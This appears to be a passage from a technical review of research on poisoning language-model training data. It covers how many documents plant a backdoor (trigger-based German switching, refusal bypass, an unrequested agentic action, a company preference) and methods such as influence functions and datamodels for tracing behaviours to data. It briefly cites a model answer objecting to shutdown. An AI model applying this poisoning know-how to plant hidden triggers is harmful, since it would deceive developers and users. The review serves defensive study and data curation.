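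Training a small model on an unusually large dataset would dilute the poisoned documents without the benefit of a larger model. Souly and colleagues' extra runs with half and double the data address this case, but only over a fourfold range of dataset sizes.

### Spacing and order

To study the effect of spacing with less compute, Souly and colleagues resumed pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from a checkpoint. The backdoor was the switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and the backdoor had similar success rates in models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples.

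The amount of clean text the model had already trained on made no difference either. The researchers took checkpoints from 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches into pretraining and trained each on batches of only poisoned examples. At the same learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, all three had a strong backdoor after four batches.

Packing many poisoned examples into one batch made each one less effective. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive weight updates on poisoned data to learn the behaviour. With one update per batch of 1,024 examples, 5,120 poisoned examples are enough for 50 updates if they fill a tenth of each batch, but only ten if they fill half. A few hundred documents scattered over a long pretraining run would nearly all fall in separate batches, so the number of updates on poisoned data would about equal the number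 of poisoned documents. This would help explain why the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data, but the researchers leave the hypothesis for further work. It is consistent with Huang and colleagues' timing experiment, in which models learned less from examples that arrived in large, widely spaced groups.

The effect of order was clearest in fine-tuning. Spreading the poisoned examples evenly worked best, and backdoors from poisoned data at the start mostly faded during the clean training that followed. However, 20 examples could create a backdoor at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end. Souly and colleagues conclude that the earlier clean fine-tuning had made the behaviour harder to learn, though they have no good explanation of why. With 100 or more examples, poisoning at the end was very effective, provided the learning rate had not fallen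 too low.

The Bayesian posterior does not depend on the order of the examples, so these results are evidence against treating fine-tuning as sampling from that posterior, at least when the model goes through the data only once.

### Fine-tuning and later clean training

For the main fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They fitted this formula to the results:

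S = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^k)

Here S is the success rate, n is the size of the dataset and k is the number of poisoned examples. For a success rate of 50%, the formula gives about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in one of 100,000. The number needed grows roughly with the logarithm of the logarithm of n, so "near-constant" describes it better than "constant". Other formulas could fit the same results, so extrapolating from this one would be risky.

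The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service to switch from English to German. The attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate mattered more than the dataset's size. In the 1,000-example dataset, lowering the rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. A count measured with one training recipe may therefore be several times too high or too low for another.

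Further training on clean data weakens a backdoor, often slowly. In Pythia, the backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean training steps. A backdoor trained in with five poisoned batches near the end of pretraining still partly worked after about 1,000 clean batches. In Llama, the success rate fell almost to zero after 100,000 clean fine-tuning examples.

Examples that directly oppose the behaviour can work much faster. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5-turbo that switched to German after the trigger, using German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. The models and training methods differ too much for an exact comparison, but clean data seem to remove a backdoor efficiently only when they relate to the planted behaviour.

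### Other behaviours need other counts

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with a more complicated behaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, to carry out an extra, unrequested action whenever a trigger was present. Across 161 runs, they varied the numbers of poisoned and benign examples separately, and they counted a backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests.

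No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the behaviour, even when those examples made up nearly half of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. The success rate did not rise steadily with the poisoned share of the data. When the share was 25% to 35%, 22 of 48 runs succeeded, but only 6 of 17 did when it was 35% to 45%. This supports the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters, although the number of benign examples varied only fourfold and larger datasets also meant more training steps.

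Near the threshold, the success rate depended heavily on the seed. With 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 benign examples, four seeds gave success rates of 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%. Their final training losses differed by less than 0.007, so the loss was little help in predicting which run would fail. Pallakonda and colleagues do not estimate a probability of success for any single setting, because four seeds are too few.

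An even larger number of poisoned documents had little effect in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with Souly and colleagues' paper. The researchers pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, then trained them to carry out tasks on a computer, using only clean data. With 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the data, a model with 4 billion parameters produced the backdoor's unwanted command at least once in 32 attempts on only 1.4% of triggered prompts. With about 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1% of the data, it did so on 20% of them.

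This test used ten times as many documents as the gibberish experiment and had much less effect, but the two tests differ in more than the behaviour. The 2,500 documents were short and came to about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' set of 250. The command was also tested after a long period of clean training, whereas Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish during pretraining. Each of the lower doses was run with only one seed. The figure of 250 documents seems to apply to one simple behaviour, measured before any later training could erase it.

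Hu and colleagues also found that poisoning worked much better on larger models. With a different trigger and 0.1% poisoned data, the success rate rose from 13% in a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 52% with 1.7 billion and 93% with 4 billion. All three models had trained on the same amount of text, so size itself helped, as it did with Huang and colleagues' rare tasks.

Theory does not yet explain why the number of poisoned documents needed would be constant. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyses a single artificial neuron, which is simple enough to solve exactly, and calculates how strong a trigger must be when a fraction π of one class of training examples is poisoned. The required strength is proportional to π^(−1/2) if the neuron's features are fixed in advance, and to π^(−1/4) if it can adapt a feature to the trigger. Cutting the poisoned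 fraction by a factor of 100 therefore requires a trigger ten times stronger with fixed features, but only 3.2 times stronger with an adaptable one. For small fractions, accuracy on clean inputs changes only in proportion to π², so the backdoor hardly affects the results of an ordinary test.

This helps explain why a tiny fraction of poisoned documents can be enough in networks that learn their own features. But a fixed number of documents makes up a smaller fraction of a larger dataset, so the required strength still rises. It would rise by a factor of about 2.2 between the 12 billion and 260 billion tokens in Souly and colleagues' main comparison.

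### Gradual changes can also depend on the count

An effect can depend on the number of examples rather than their share without being a switch. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted text that favoured one company over a competitor, with no trigger. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, with poisoned text making up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training data. They measured how often each model preferred statements that favoured the chosen company. Clean models did so 52% to 55% of the time.

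Multiplying each share by the size of the dataset gives the absolute amount of poisoned text:

| Model | Share poisoned | Poisoned tokens | Increase in preference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 |
| 260 million | 0.001% | 104,000 | 6.5 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
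| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5.2 million | 18.7 |

All 15 combinations of model and share lie roughly on one curve, which rises gently with the amount of poisoned text and levels off at about 20 points. The smallest and largest models moved by nearly the same amount when trained on similar amounts of poisoned text, although one had trained on 20 times as much clean text as the other. The amount of poisoned text therefore predicts the effect well, but the effect is a gradual shift rather than a sudden switch. However, the scores are averages over many pairs of statements and could hide abrupt changes on individual pairs.

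Most of this shift disappeared after clean instruction tuning, which trains a model to answer requests. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, at most 3.3 points remained. Larger models generally kept less of the effect, whereas Hu and colleagues' backdoor remained stronger in larger models after clean training.

A model's general output quality also changes gradually. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a varying share ε of the pretraining data and measured perplexity on clean text, but did not measure backdoors. The relative increase in perplexity was close to a power law, Cε^a, with no threshold, where C and a varied with model size and the length of training. If this relationship holds for larger datasets, a fixed number of bad documents does less harm to overall quality as the dataset grows, even if the same number can still plant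 a backdoor.

### Adding a behaviour and replacing a rule

A model with a backdoor and a model without one can give the same answers on all clean text. Clean text is therefore ambiguous between the two, and adding more of it does little to discourage the backdoor. Only the poisoned documents distinguish them, and these all favour the backdoor. One would therefore expect the number of poisoned documents needed to depend very little on the amount of clean text.

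Replacing the model's ordinary behaviour is much harder. A model that wrote gibberish after every prompt would have a high loss on all the clean text, and fitting 250 poisoned documents could not make up for that. In Pallakonda and colleagues' experiments, for example, models could learn to perform the extra action only after the trigger or on ordinary requests too, but the second rule was wrong on every benign example. The table shows how often the models with an installed backdoor performed the action without the trigger.

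| Benign examples | Models with the backdoor | Median rate without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 795 | 11 | 94% |
| 1,193 | 10 | 86% |
| 1,591 | 7 | 13% |
| 1,988 | 7 | 0.5% |
| 2,386 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 3,181 | 23 | 0.3% |

When there were at least as many benign examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 models performed the action on at most 2% of ordinary requests. When poisoned examples outnumbered benign ones, only 7 of 27 did. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether a model learned the action, and their ratio to benign examples determined whether the action spread to ordinary requests. In a large clean dataset, benign documents would still far outnumber a few hundred poisoned ones.

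The invented classifier's choice between the colour rule and the shape rule lies somewhere between these cases. A few blue circles labelled A resemble poisoned documents in that nothing in the original data contradicts them. But the classifier can memorize them as exceptions, and a backdoor is such an exception. The poisoning results show that a model can learn an exception from very few examples while keeping its other behaviour intact, but not that the same number would make it abandon the colour rule. In the maze games, the ordinary levels did not contradict the goal of reaching the cheese either, yet agents kept pursuing the wrong goal until contrary levels made up 1% to 10% of the total.

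A small number of examples can have a large effect even without an artificial trigger. In one of Bowen and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored close to the maximum for bias against one politician after five passes through a dataset with at most 100 biased examples. Most of the GPT models in the study did not learn the backdoor from similar numbers of examples. The other examples in the bias test were extracts from books, which would rarely have contradicted the new opinion, so the politician's name could work much like a trigger. The effects of narrow training can also extend beyond its subject, as research on emergent misalignment has shown.

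A direct test of whether rules switch as easily as backdoors form would keep the number of contrary examples fixed while increasing the ambiguous data a hundredfold. The test inputs should share nothing with the contrary examples except the feature that separates the rules. If all the added blue circles came from one source and had the same watermark, the classifier might use shape only when it detected the watermark. It would then appear to have switched to the shape rule when tested on more pictures from that source, even though it still used colour on all other pictures.

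## Estimating which examples a behaviour depends on

To run a dose series, a curator has to know which kind of example to vary. Often the curator knows only the behaviour and must first find the examples responsible in a large dataset. Training data attribution means estimating how much each training example contributed to a behaviour.

Ideally, the curator would know how the model would behave if it were retrained with any given set of examples removed. Measuring this for every set is impossible in practice, even for a small dataset. The standard image dataset CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training pictures. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) could train a classifier on half of them in 17 seconds on one graphics processor. At that speed, leaving out each picture in turn would take ten days, and leaving out each pair would take about 670 years. Leaving out each set of ten would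 require about 3 × 10⁴⁰ training runs.

The result also depends on the seed, so an attribution can estimate either how models trained without the examples would behave on average, or how one particular model would have behaved without them, given the same starting weights and data order.

### Influence functions

An influence function uses calculus to estimate the effect of giving one training example slightly more or less weight, without retraining the model. The idea comes from 1970s statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017) brought it to deep learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

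Let L(w) be the average loss over n training examples, and let ŵ be the weights that minimize it. If an example z gets extra weight ε, training minimizes L(w) + εℓ(z, w) instead, where ℓ(z, w) is the loss on z. At the new minimum, w(ε), the slope in every direction is zero:

∇L(w(ε)) + ε∇ℓ(z, w(ε)) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε and then setting ε to zero gives

H (dw/dε) + ∇ℓ(z, ŵ) = 0

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L, which describes how sharply the loss curves around ŵ. Solving for dw/dε gives −H⁻¹∇ℓ. Now let φ(w) stand for the behaviour of interest, such as the loss on a test input. By the chain rule,

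dφ/dε = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ

Removing z corresponds to ε = −1/n, so the predicted change in φ is (1/n)∇φᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ. The predicted change for a set of examples is the sum of the predicted changes for each example.

Each factor has a separate job:

- ∇ℓ measures how hard the example pulls on the weights, and in which direction. It is close to zero if the model already gets the example right with high confidence.
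- H⁻¹ accounts for the other training data. If moving the weights in some direction would sharply raise the loss on other examples, the curvature in that direction is high and z can move the weights only a little.
- ∇φ measures how much the behaviour depends on each weight.

The approximation's error grows with the number of examples removed, as an ordinary average shows. The average of n numbers is the w that minimizes the mean of ½(w − x)², for which H = 1 and ∇ℓ = w − x. If 100 numbers average 10 and one of them is 110, the formula predicts that removing it lowers the average by 1.00, and the true fall is 1.01. If ten of the numbers are 110 and the average is still 10, the predicted fall from removing all ten is 10, and the true fall is 11.1.

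Koh and Liang showed why the curvature term matters with a classifier that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s. Many training images of 7s made the classifier less likely to recognize a particular test image of a 7, because they looked so different from it. Without H⁻¹, the formula counted every training image of a 7 as helpful. They also tested the full formula on logistic regression, a simple classifier whose loss has a single minimum. They took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on one misclassified digit and retrained without each one in turn. The loss on that digit changed by close to the predicted amount.

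### Making the formula usable on language models

The derivation assumes that training has reached a unique minimum. Neural networks have many minima, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. To address this, researchers usually replace H with a similar matrix that has no negative curvature and add a small constant to its diagonal.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, explain that the formula then estimates a slightly different quantity, namely how the weights would change if the model fitted the extra example better while staying close to its current weights and outputs. They therefore expect it to miss the formation of complex circuits and large-scale rearrangements such as grokking, and a switch between rules could well be such a change.

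The other obstacle is the size of the curvature matrix. A single layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its matrix has a trillion entries. An approximation called K-FAC treats each layer separately and builds its matrix from two smaller ones with a million entries each. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other how the gradients at its outputs vary together. EK-FAC, the version Grosse and colleagues used, then measures the curvature again along the main directions of those two matrices, which makes the approximation more accurate.

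Gradient similarity, the method that needs the least compute, ignores curvature by setting H to the identity matrix, so the score depends only on how closely the training example's gradient matches the test input's. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) compared it with K-FAC and with TrackStar, which estimates curvature from correlations among compressed gradients. In language models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens, the top-ranked examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the grammatical pattern or fact in question.

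Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to models with up to 52 billion parameters. They still needed a gradient for every training sequence they considered, and searching the whole training set would take as much compute as pretraining. They therefore searched only part of it, either processing dozens of queries at once or first shortlisting 10,000 sequences by the words they shared with the query.

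One query was an answer in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential sequences shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the answer but had little to do with its meaning. In the largest model, a curator who searched for the answer's wording would miss the two most influential sequences. The first was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay, and the second was about a man close to death in a desert.

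Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), which summarizes the same research, adds that a small fraction of the data typically accounts for most of the influence. That influence is still spread over many sequences, none of which contributes much on its own, so removing a few of the top-ranked ones may do little. Grosse and colleagues checked their approximation against the altered question described above, so the rankings do not show what retraining without those sequences would do.

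### Differentiating through the whole training run

Newer methods do not need to assume that training ended at a minimum. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) treat the training run as one long calculation whose inputs include a weight for each example. They work backwards from the measured behaviour through every update, adding up each example's contribution. One backward pass gives the exact derivative of the behaviour with respect to every example's weight, for one seed and data order.

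To test predictions like these, researchers remove random subsets of the training data, retrain, and calculate the rank correlation between predicted and actual results. They call this correlation the linear datamodeling score. With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 on a CIFAR-10 classifier, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. On a fine-tuned language model with 2 billion parameters, it scored 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. Its scores fell as the researchers removed more data, because a derivative describes only small changes.

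Each backward pass takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, and each measured behaviour needs its own pass. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of passes by measuring combinations of test inputs and estimating the individual influences from the results. With 100 passes for 500 test inputs, its best method scored 0.45 on CIFAR-10 and 0.55 on a small language model for the accuracy of its estimates. The exact method, which uses all 500 passes, scored 0.91 and 0.995.

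A curator who wants to explain the average result on an OOD test needs only one pass, not one per input, because the average is a single quantity. This holds only if the result is a continuous score, such as the loss.

Other methods approximate the same calculation with less compute, but their accuracy depends on the details of training. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) note that these methods usually assume plain SGD, whereas developers train nearly all modern models with AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight. The researchers compared the estimates with the true effect of leaving one example out of one update. Accounting for AdamW raised the correlation from 0.43 to 0.83 for GPT-2 at one learning rate. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, it raised the correlation from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest learning rate tested,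 but only from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest. In tests on small image classifiers, errors also grew with the amount of training that followed the update.

MAGIC also requires that a small change in the examples' weights not change the derivative much, and many standard training recipes do not meet this condition. Ilyas and Engstrom found that running a few hundred ordinary training steps first is enough to fix the problem, but MAGIC then cannot attribute anything to the examples used in those steps. If a model settles on a rule that early, MAGIC leaves out the examples that mattered most.

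### Datamodels

Ilyas, Park and their co-authors trained many models on random subsets of the data and recorded how each one did on a given test image. They then fitted a simple function, which they call a datamodel, to predict the result from the list of training images used. This method uses no gradients of the training process.

For CIFAR-10, they trained 300,000 classifiers, each on a random half of the training set. For every test image, they recorded the margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the other classes. A positive margin means that the classifier is right. The datamodel for one test image is

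g(S) = θ₀ + Σ θᵢ, summed over the training images i in the subset S

Each coefficient θᵢ estimates how much training image i adds to the margin. The researchers chose the coefficients that minimized the squared prediction error plus a penalty on their total absolute size, which pushes the coefficients of irrelevant images to zero. A fit to 10,000 classifiers with the penalty predicted new results better than a fit to all 300,000 classifiers without it.

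They then tested the datamodels on new random halves of the training set. The correlation between the predicted margins and the true margins, averaged over 100 classifiers for each subset, was above 0.99. The datamodels also predicted the effect of removing chosen groups of 10 to 1,280 images from the full training set, although they had been fitted only to much smaller random subsets. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.96 on CIFAR-10, for datamodels fitted to random halves of the data, and 0.90 on a dataset of satellite images, for datamodels fitted to random subsets of three quarters.

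The same 300,000 classifiers covered all 10,000 test images, and an eight-GPU machine could train them in about a week. For a large language model, even a few hundred pretraining runs would be far too expensive. Datamodels also predict averages over seeds, so they do not show whether the results from individual seeds form two clusters.

### How few examples can flip a prediction

Since a datamodel is a sum, it also gives a quick estimate of how many examples a prediction depends on. Suppose a picture has a margin of 1.2 and each of a group of training pictures contributes 0.15. Removing eight of them would reduce the margin to zero, and removing a ninth would make it negative, which would change the predicted answer.

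For each of 300 random CIFAR-10 test images, Ilyas and colleagues removed the training images with the largest coefficients, first 10, then 20, 40 and so on, and retrained each time. They used the results to estimate how many removals would bring the average margin to zero, and added 20% to be safe. For over 90% of the test images, further retraining confirmed that removing the resulting set led to a wrong answer on average.

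For about half of the test images, removing 250 or fewer training images (0.5% of the training set) was enough to flip the model's prediction. The paper's introduction gives this figure as fewer than 200. For a fifth of the test images, removing fewer than 40 was enough. These numbers are upper limits, because a smaller set might also have worked. Mislabeling chosen training images had a stronger effect than removing them, and 35 wrong labels were enough to flip the prediction for half of the test images.

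Text classifiers can be just as sensitive. In *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023) searched for the smallest set of training texts whose removal would flip a prediction. They used influence functions to estimate how removing each text would change the predicted probability, then added up the largest effects until the total was enough to cross the decision threshold. A refined version updated the weights as if those texts were gone, recalculated the effects and looked for a smaller set. The table gives its results for classifiers that used word counts.

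| Task | Test texts for which the method found a set | Test texts whose prediction flipped on retraining | Average size of set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 78% | 78% | 151 |
| Essay grades | 12% | 11% | 134 |
| Emotions | 91% | 91% | 345 |
| Hate speech | 67% | 60% | 415 |
| Tweets | 99% | 91% | 177 |

The predictions were less reliable when the classifiers used BERT features. With these features, the method found a set for 90% of the test tweets, but only 68% of the predictions flipped on retraining. All the classifiers were logistic regressions, for which influence functions work best, so the success rates probably do not carry over to neural networks trained from scratch.

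Some of the sets were tiny. One classifier misclassified a favourable film review as negative, and removing a single training review that also mentioned sex and drugs would have corrected the error. Confident predictions generally depended on larger sets, but there were many exceptions, so a high predicted probability doesn't guarantee that a prediction depends on many training examples.

As Yang and colleagues note, Broderick and colleagues had already developed a similar method in 2020 to check whether removing a small part of the data changes the conclusions of economic studies. In a hypothetical study, 1,000 households receive a loan and their incomes rise by $5 on average, but five of them gain $2,000 each. Without those five, the average is a loss of about $5. Removing 0.5% of the data reverses the conclusion, even though the method of analysis is the same.

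### One flipped prediction is not a change of rule

The same is true of a classifier. In the case with a margin of 1.2, suppose the picture is a blue circle and the classifier labels it A, as the shape rule does. Removing nine supporting pictures lowers the margin by 1.35, which is enough to change the label to B because the picture was close to the decision boundary. If another blue circle had the same nine supporters but a margin of 6, its margin would fall only to 4.65 and it would keep the label A.

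If the classifier had switched from the shape rule to the colour rule, its predictions for nearly all blue circles would change to B, including those with large margins. The CIFAR-10 results do not show such a broad change, because the researchers chose a separate set of training images for each test image. Half of the predictions can be fragile even if no small set of training images would change many of them together.

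A curator looking for examples that affect the choice of rule needs a φ that distinguishes the rules over a whole OOD test. For the blue circles, φ could be the logit for A minus the logit for B, averaged over many pictures. Sindlinger and colleagues use a similar contrast for grammar, subtracting an example's influence on an incorrect sentence from its influence on a nearly identical correct one. This removes most of the influence of shared words or subject matter. For a broad behaviour such as emergent misalignment, φ would have to cover many unrelated questions. Wang and Murfet's susceptibilities can be used similarly when the quantity of interest is a solution's complexity.

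Researchers can then test the highest-ranked examples by retraining with enough seeds to tell a shift from a switch. Retraining is essential because *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reviews studies in which influence estimates for language models sometimes correspond only weakly to what happens when the data is changed.

### Tracing an internal mechanism to its data

φ can also measure a mechanism inside the network instead of an output. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, applied this idea to induction heads, the attention heads that do the copying in an induction circuit. They used EK-FAC, but calculated influence only through the weights of the chosen head, with φ measuring how well that head did its job.

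The researchers worked with four Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters. They scored all the training samples from the period in which induction heads normally form, then repeated that part of the training with changed data. Removing the highest-scoring samples, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the heads, and inserting extra copies of those samples made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating the same number of random samples had almost no effect, so the high-scoring samples mattered more than most. The interventions had similar effects on previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one.

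Many of the top samples were highly repetitive text, such as XML, LaTeX and computer code, and some were meaningless repeated strings. Someone cleaning a dataset might well discard such text as noise. When the researchers changed the data to strengthen or weaken induction heads, the models became correspondingly better or worse at using earlier text to predict later text.

In most cases, however, the heads ended up about equally strong with or without the intervention. The samples mainly affected when the mechanism formed. In the Pythia models, induction heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95% of the samples in part of the critical period. Wang and Murfet's reweighting had a larger effect and could almost completely prevent the induction circuit from forming.

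The heads formed abruptly, but the influential samples were spread evenly through the training data. Samples from well before or after the transition also worked when the researchers moved them into that period. Chen, Luo and Pan conclude that the relevant training signal builds up steadily until the head forms. A sudden change therefore does not mean that unusual examples arrived at that moment. The timing can still matter to a curator, because two runs that would eventually reach the same result can look very different if training stops when only one has formed the head.

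The researchers also had a language model describe the patterns in the top samples and write programs to generate more text like them. Adding this text raised the induction score at the end of the training period by 10% to 16% in all four models. For the largest model, patterns found with the smallest model raised the score from 0.508 to 0.558, while patterns found with the largest model raised it only to 0.521. For this mechanism, at least, a curator could search for influential data in a small model and use the results in one more than ten times its size.

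## When influence estimates mislead

Influence functions and linear datamodels both predict the effect of removing a set of examples by adding up one number per example. Near a switch in which behaviour the model generalizes, this sum can be badly wrong because the effect of removing one example depends on which others remain.

### Sums near a threshold

In the invented case where a shortcut and a general rule tie at 20 contrary examples, each contrary example multiplies the odds of the general rule by 100. With 30 in the training set, the odds are 10^20 to 1. Removing one lowers them to 10^18 to 1, and practically every run still follows the general rule. Removing 11 instead leaves 19, and 99% of runs follow the shortcut.

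An influence function extrapolates from the slope at the current dataset. If p is the probability of the general rule, the slope is 4.6·p(1 − p) per contrary example, where 4.6 is the shortcut's loss on each one, in nats. The table shows the estimated and actual fall in p, in percentage points.

| Contrary examples present | Remove one: estimate | Remove one: actual | Remove 11: estimate | Remove 11: actual |
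|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 99 |
| 21 | 4.5 | 49 | 50 | 99 |
| 20 | 115 | 49 | 1,266 | 50 |

The influence estimate is far too small well above the threshold and impossibly large at the threshold. Adding up the influences of individual examples would work for the log odds, but a single trained network follows only one of the rules, so a curator cannot determine the log odds from it.

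Redundancy causes a similar failure. Suppose that either of two documents is enough to teach a model a fact. Removing only one changes nothing, so each has an influence of zero, yet removing both loses the fact. If the model instead needs both documents, removing either one loses the fact, so the sum of their influences is twice the actual effect of removing both.

Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, give a formula for a model that needs at least one item from each of several sets of alternatives G₁, …, G_k:

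v = Π_h [1 − Π_{j in G_h} (1 − z_j)]

If each set has two or more members, every item has zero influence when all the data are present. Interactions between examples also matter in ordinary text. Sindlinger and colleagues chose grammar patterns and facts that plausibly depend on specific training examples, and still found that interactions played a considerable role.

### How well summed influence predicts group effects

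Early results were encouraging. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, trained logistic regression models on five datasets. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the training points. Many groups were made up of similar points, to make the approximation as inaccurate as possible. They then retrained without each group. The summed influence estimates for each group's points ranked the groups in nearly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but usually underestimated the effect of removing a group.

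Koh and colleagues also constructed counterexamples and concluded that the agreement need not always hold. Their models had a single minimum, which moves continuously as the weights on the data change, so the models could not jump to a second solution.

Predicting the effect of a given group is easier than finding the group with the largest effect. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, proved that ranking examples by their individual effects can fail at this even in linear regression. One reason is clusters of similar points. Let h be a point's leverage, which measures how much the model's prediction at that point depends on the point's own label. If the data contain c identical copies of the point, removing all of them has

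c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

times the effect of removing one. With ten copies and h = 0.09, that is 91 times. A ranking by individual effects could pass over this cluster in favour of points that matter more on their own. Effects can also cancel, so that removing two influential points together does less than removing one of them.

An adaptive method removes the most influential example, refits the model, recalculates every score and repeats. In regression and classification tasks, including one with a small neural network, it found sets with greater influence than those chosen from a single ranking. It can still miss clusters because it chooses the first example by its individual effect.

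Hu and colleagues also criticize the linear datamodeling score, the usual test of attribution methods, because it assumes that a group's effect is the sum of its examples' effects. A method could score well because it shares that assumption. A method can also get a near-perfect score, as Ilyas and Engstrom's did, and still miss a switch entirely, because the test may not remove enough of the relevant examples to trigger it. In the invented case, removing a random 1% of the data, as they did, would take out 0.3 of the 30 contrary examples on average and would practically never take out 11.

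*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for each pair of examples. The term is positive when the two examples push the model in similar directions, which corrects for near-duplicates. On groups of similar examples, the corrected estimate matched the results of retraining better than a plain sum of individual influences did in all six combinations of dataset and model, and it raised the rank correlation by up to 0.67.

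They also used both versions to choose 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B. Over seven tasks, the average score was 63.0 with randomly chosen examples, 57.3 with the examples that had the highest individual influence, and 66.9 with the pairwise correction. The researchers say the plain ranking did poorly because its top examples tend to resemble one another.

The pairwise term can correct for overlap between examples, but it still comes from an expansion around one set of trained weights, so it cannot represent a different rule whose weights lie far from that set.

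### Influence that changes during training

An example's influence can also depend on when in training a researcher measures it. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) uses a Bayesian influence function, which measures how the losses on two examples vary together across weights sampled near a checkpoint. The influence of example i on example j is −Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ), and a negative value means giving i more weight lowers the loss on j.

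Suppose the posterior is split between two solutions, U and V, with probabilities π_U and π_V. The covariance is then the average covariance within each solution plus

π_U π_V (μ_{i,U} − μ_{i,V})(μ_{j,U} − μ_{j,V})

where μ_{i,U} is the average loss on example i under solution U. This extra term is largest when the two solutions are equally likely, and it is largest for the examples on which they disagree most. Influence can therefore peak during a transition. It can also change sign, because the covariance within one solution may differ from that within the other.

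In the invented case, the term for a pair of contrary examples is 0.25 × 4.6² ≈ 5.3 at the break-even point and nearly zero with 30 contrary examples. In practice, an estimate based on samples near one checkpoint can detect this term only if those samples include both solutions.

Lee and colleagues first tested the predictions on a two-layer linear network that learned the features of eight plants and animals. It learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally similar species such as dogs and cats. Training on "dog" helped the network learn "sparrow" while it was separating animals from plants, but hindered it once the network began to separate mammals from birds. The influence peaked as each new distinction formed.

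Retraining without "dog" and a mathematical derivation both gave a similar pattern over time. The derivation is the more independent check, because the researchers had chosen the sampling settings that best matched the retraining results. They also removed "dog" for only 100 of the 10,000 passes through the data. The removal did the most harm to learning "cat" at around pass 3,000 and helped it most at around pass 6,000.

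Early in the training of a Pythia language model with 14 million parameters, examples of opening brackets improved its predictions of closing brackets, and vice versa. This influence reversed as the model learned to tell them apart. In a second model of the same size, with checkpoints every 100 steps, the influence between repeated token patterns rose sharply as induction heads formed.

A further experiment tested whether the data's effect depends on timing. The researchers trained a model with 3 million parameters and gave the tokens in such patterns four times their normal weight for 500 steps. Doing this in the first 1,500 steps delayed the induction heads or stopped stable ones from forming. Doing it between steps 4,000 and 5,500 made them form as early as step 5,000, instead of at about step 7,000. All runs used the same starting weights and data order, so the critical period might differ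 with another seed.

A score computed only at the last checkpoint estimates how the finished model would respond to a small change in the data, so it can miss what led the model to its rule. In the invented case, a model that has learned the general rule has almost no loss on the contrary examples, so their gradients are close to zero. That makes their scores close to zero too, so these examples would look unimportant even though they decided the outcome.

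### Reweighting and rewriting

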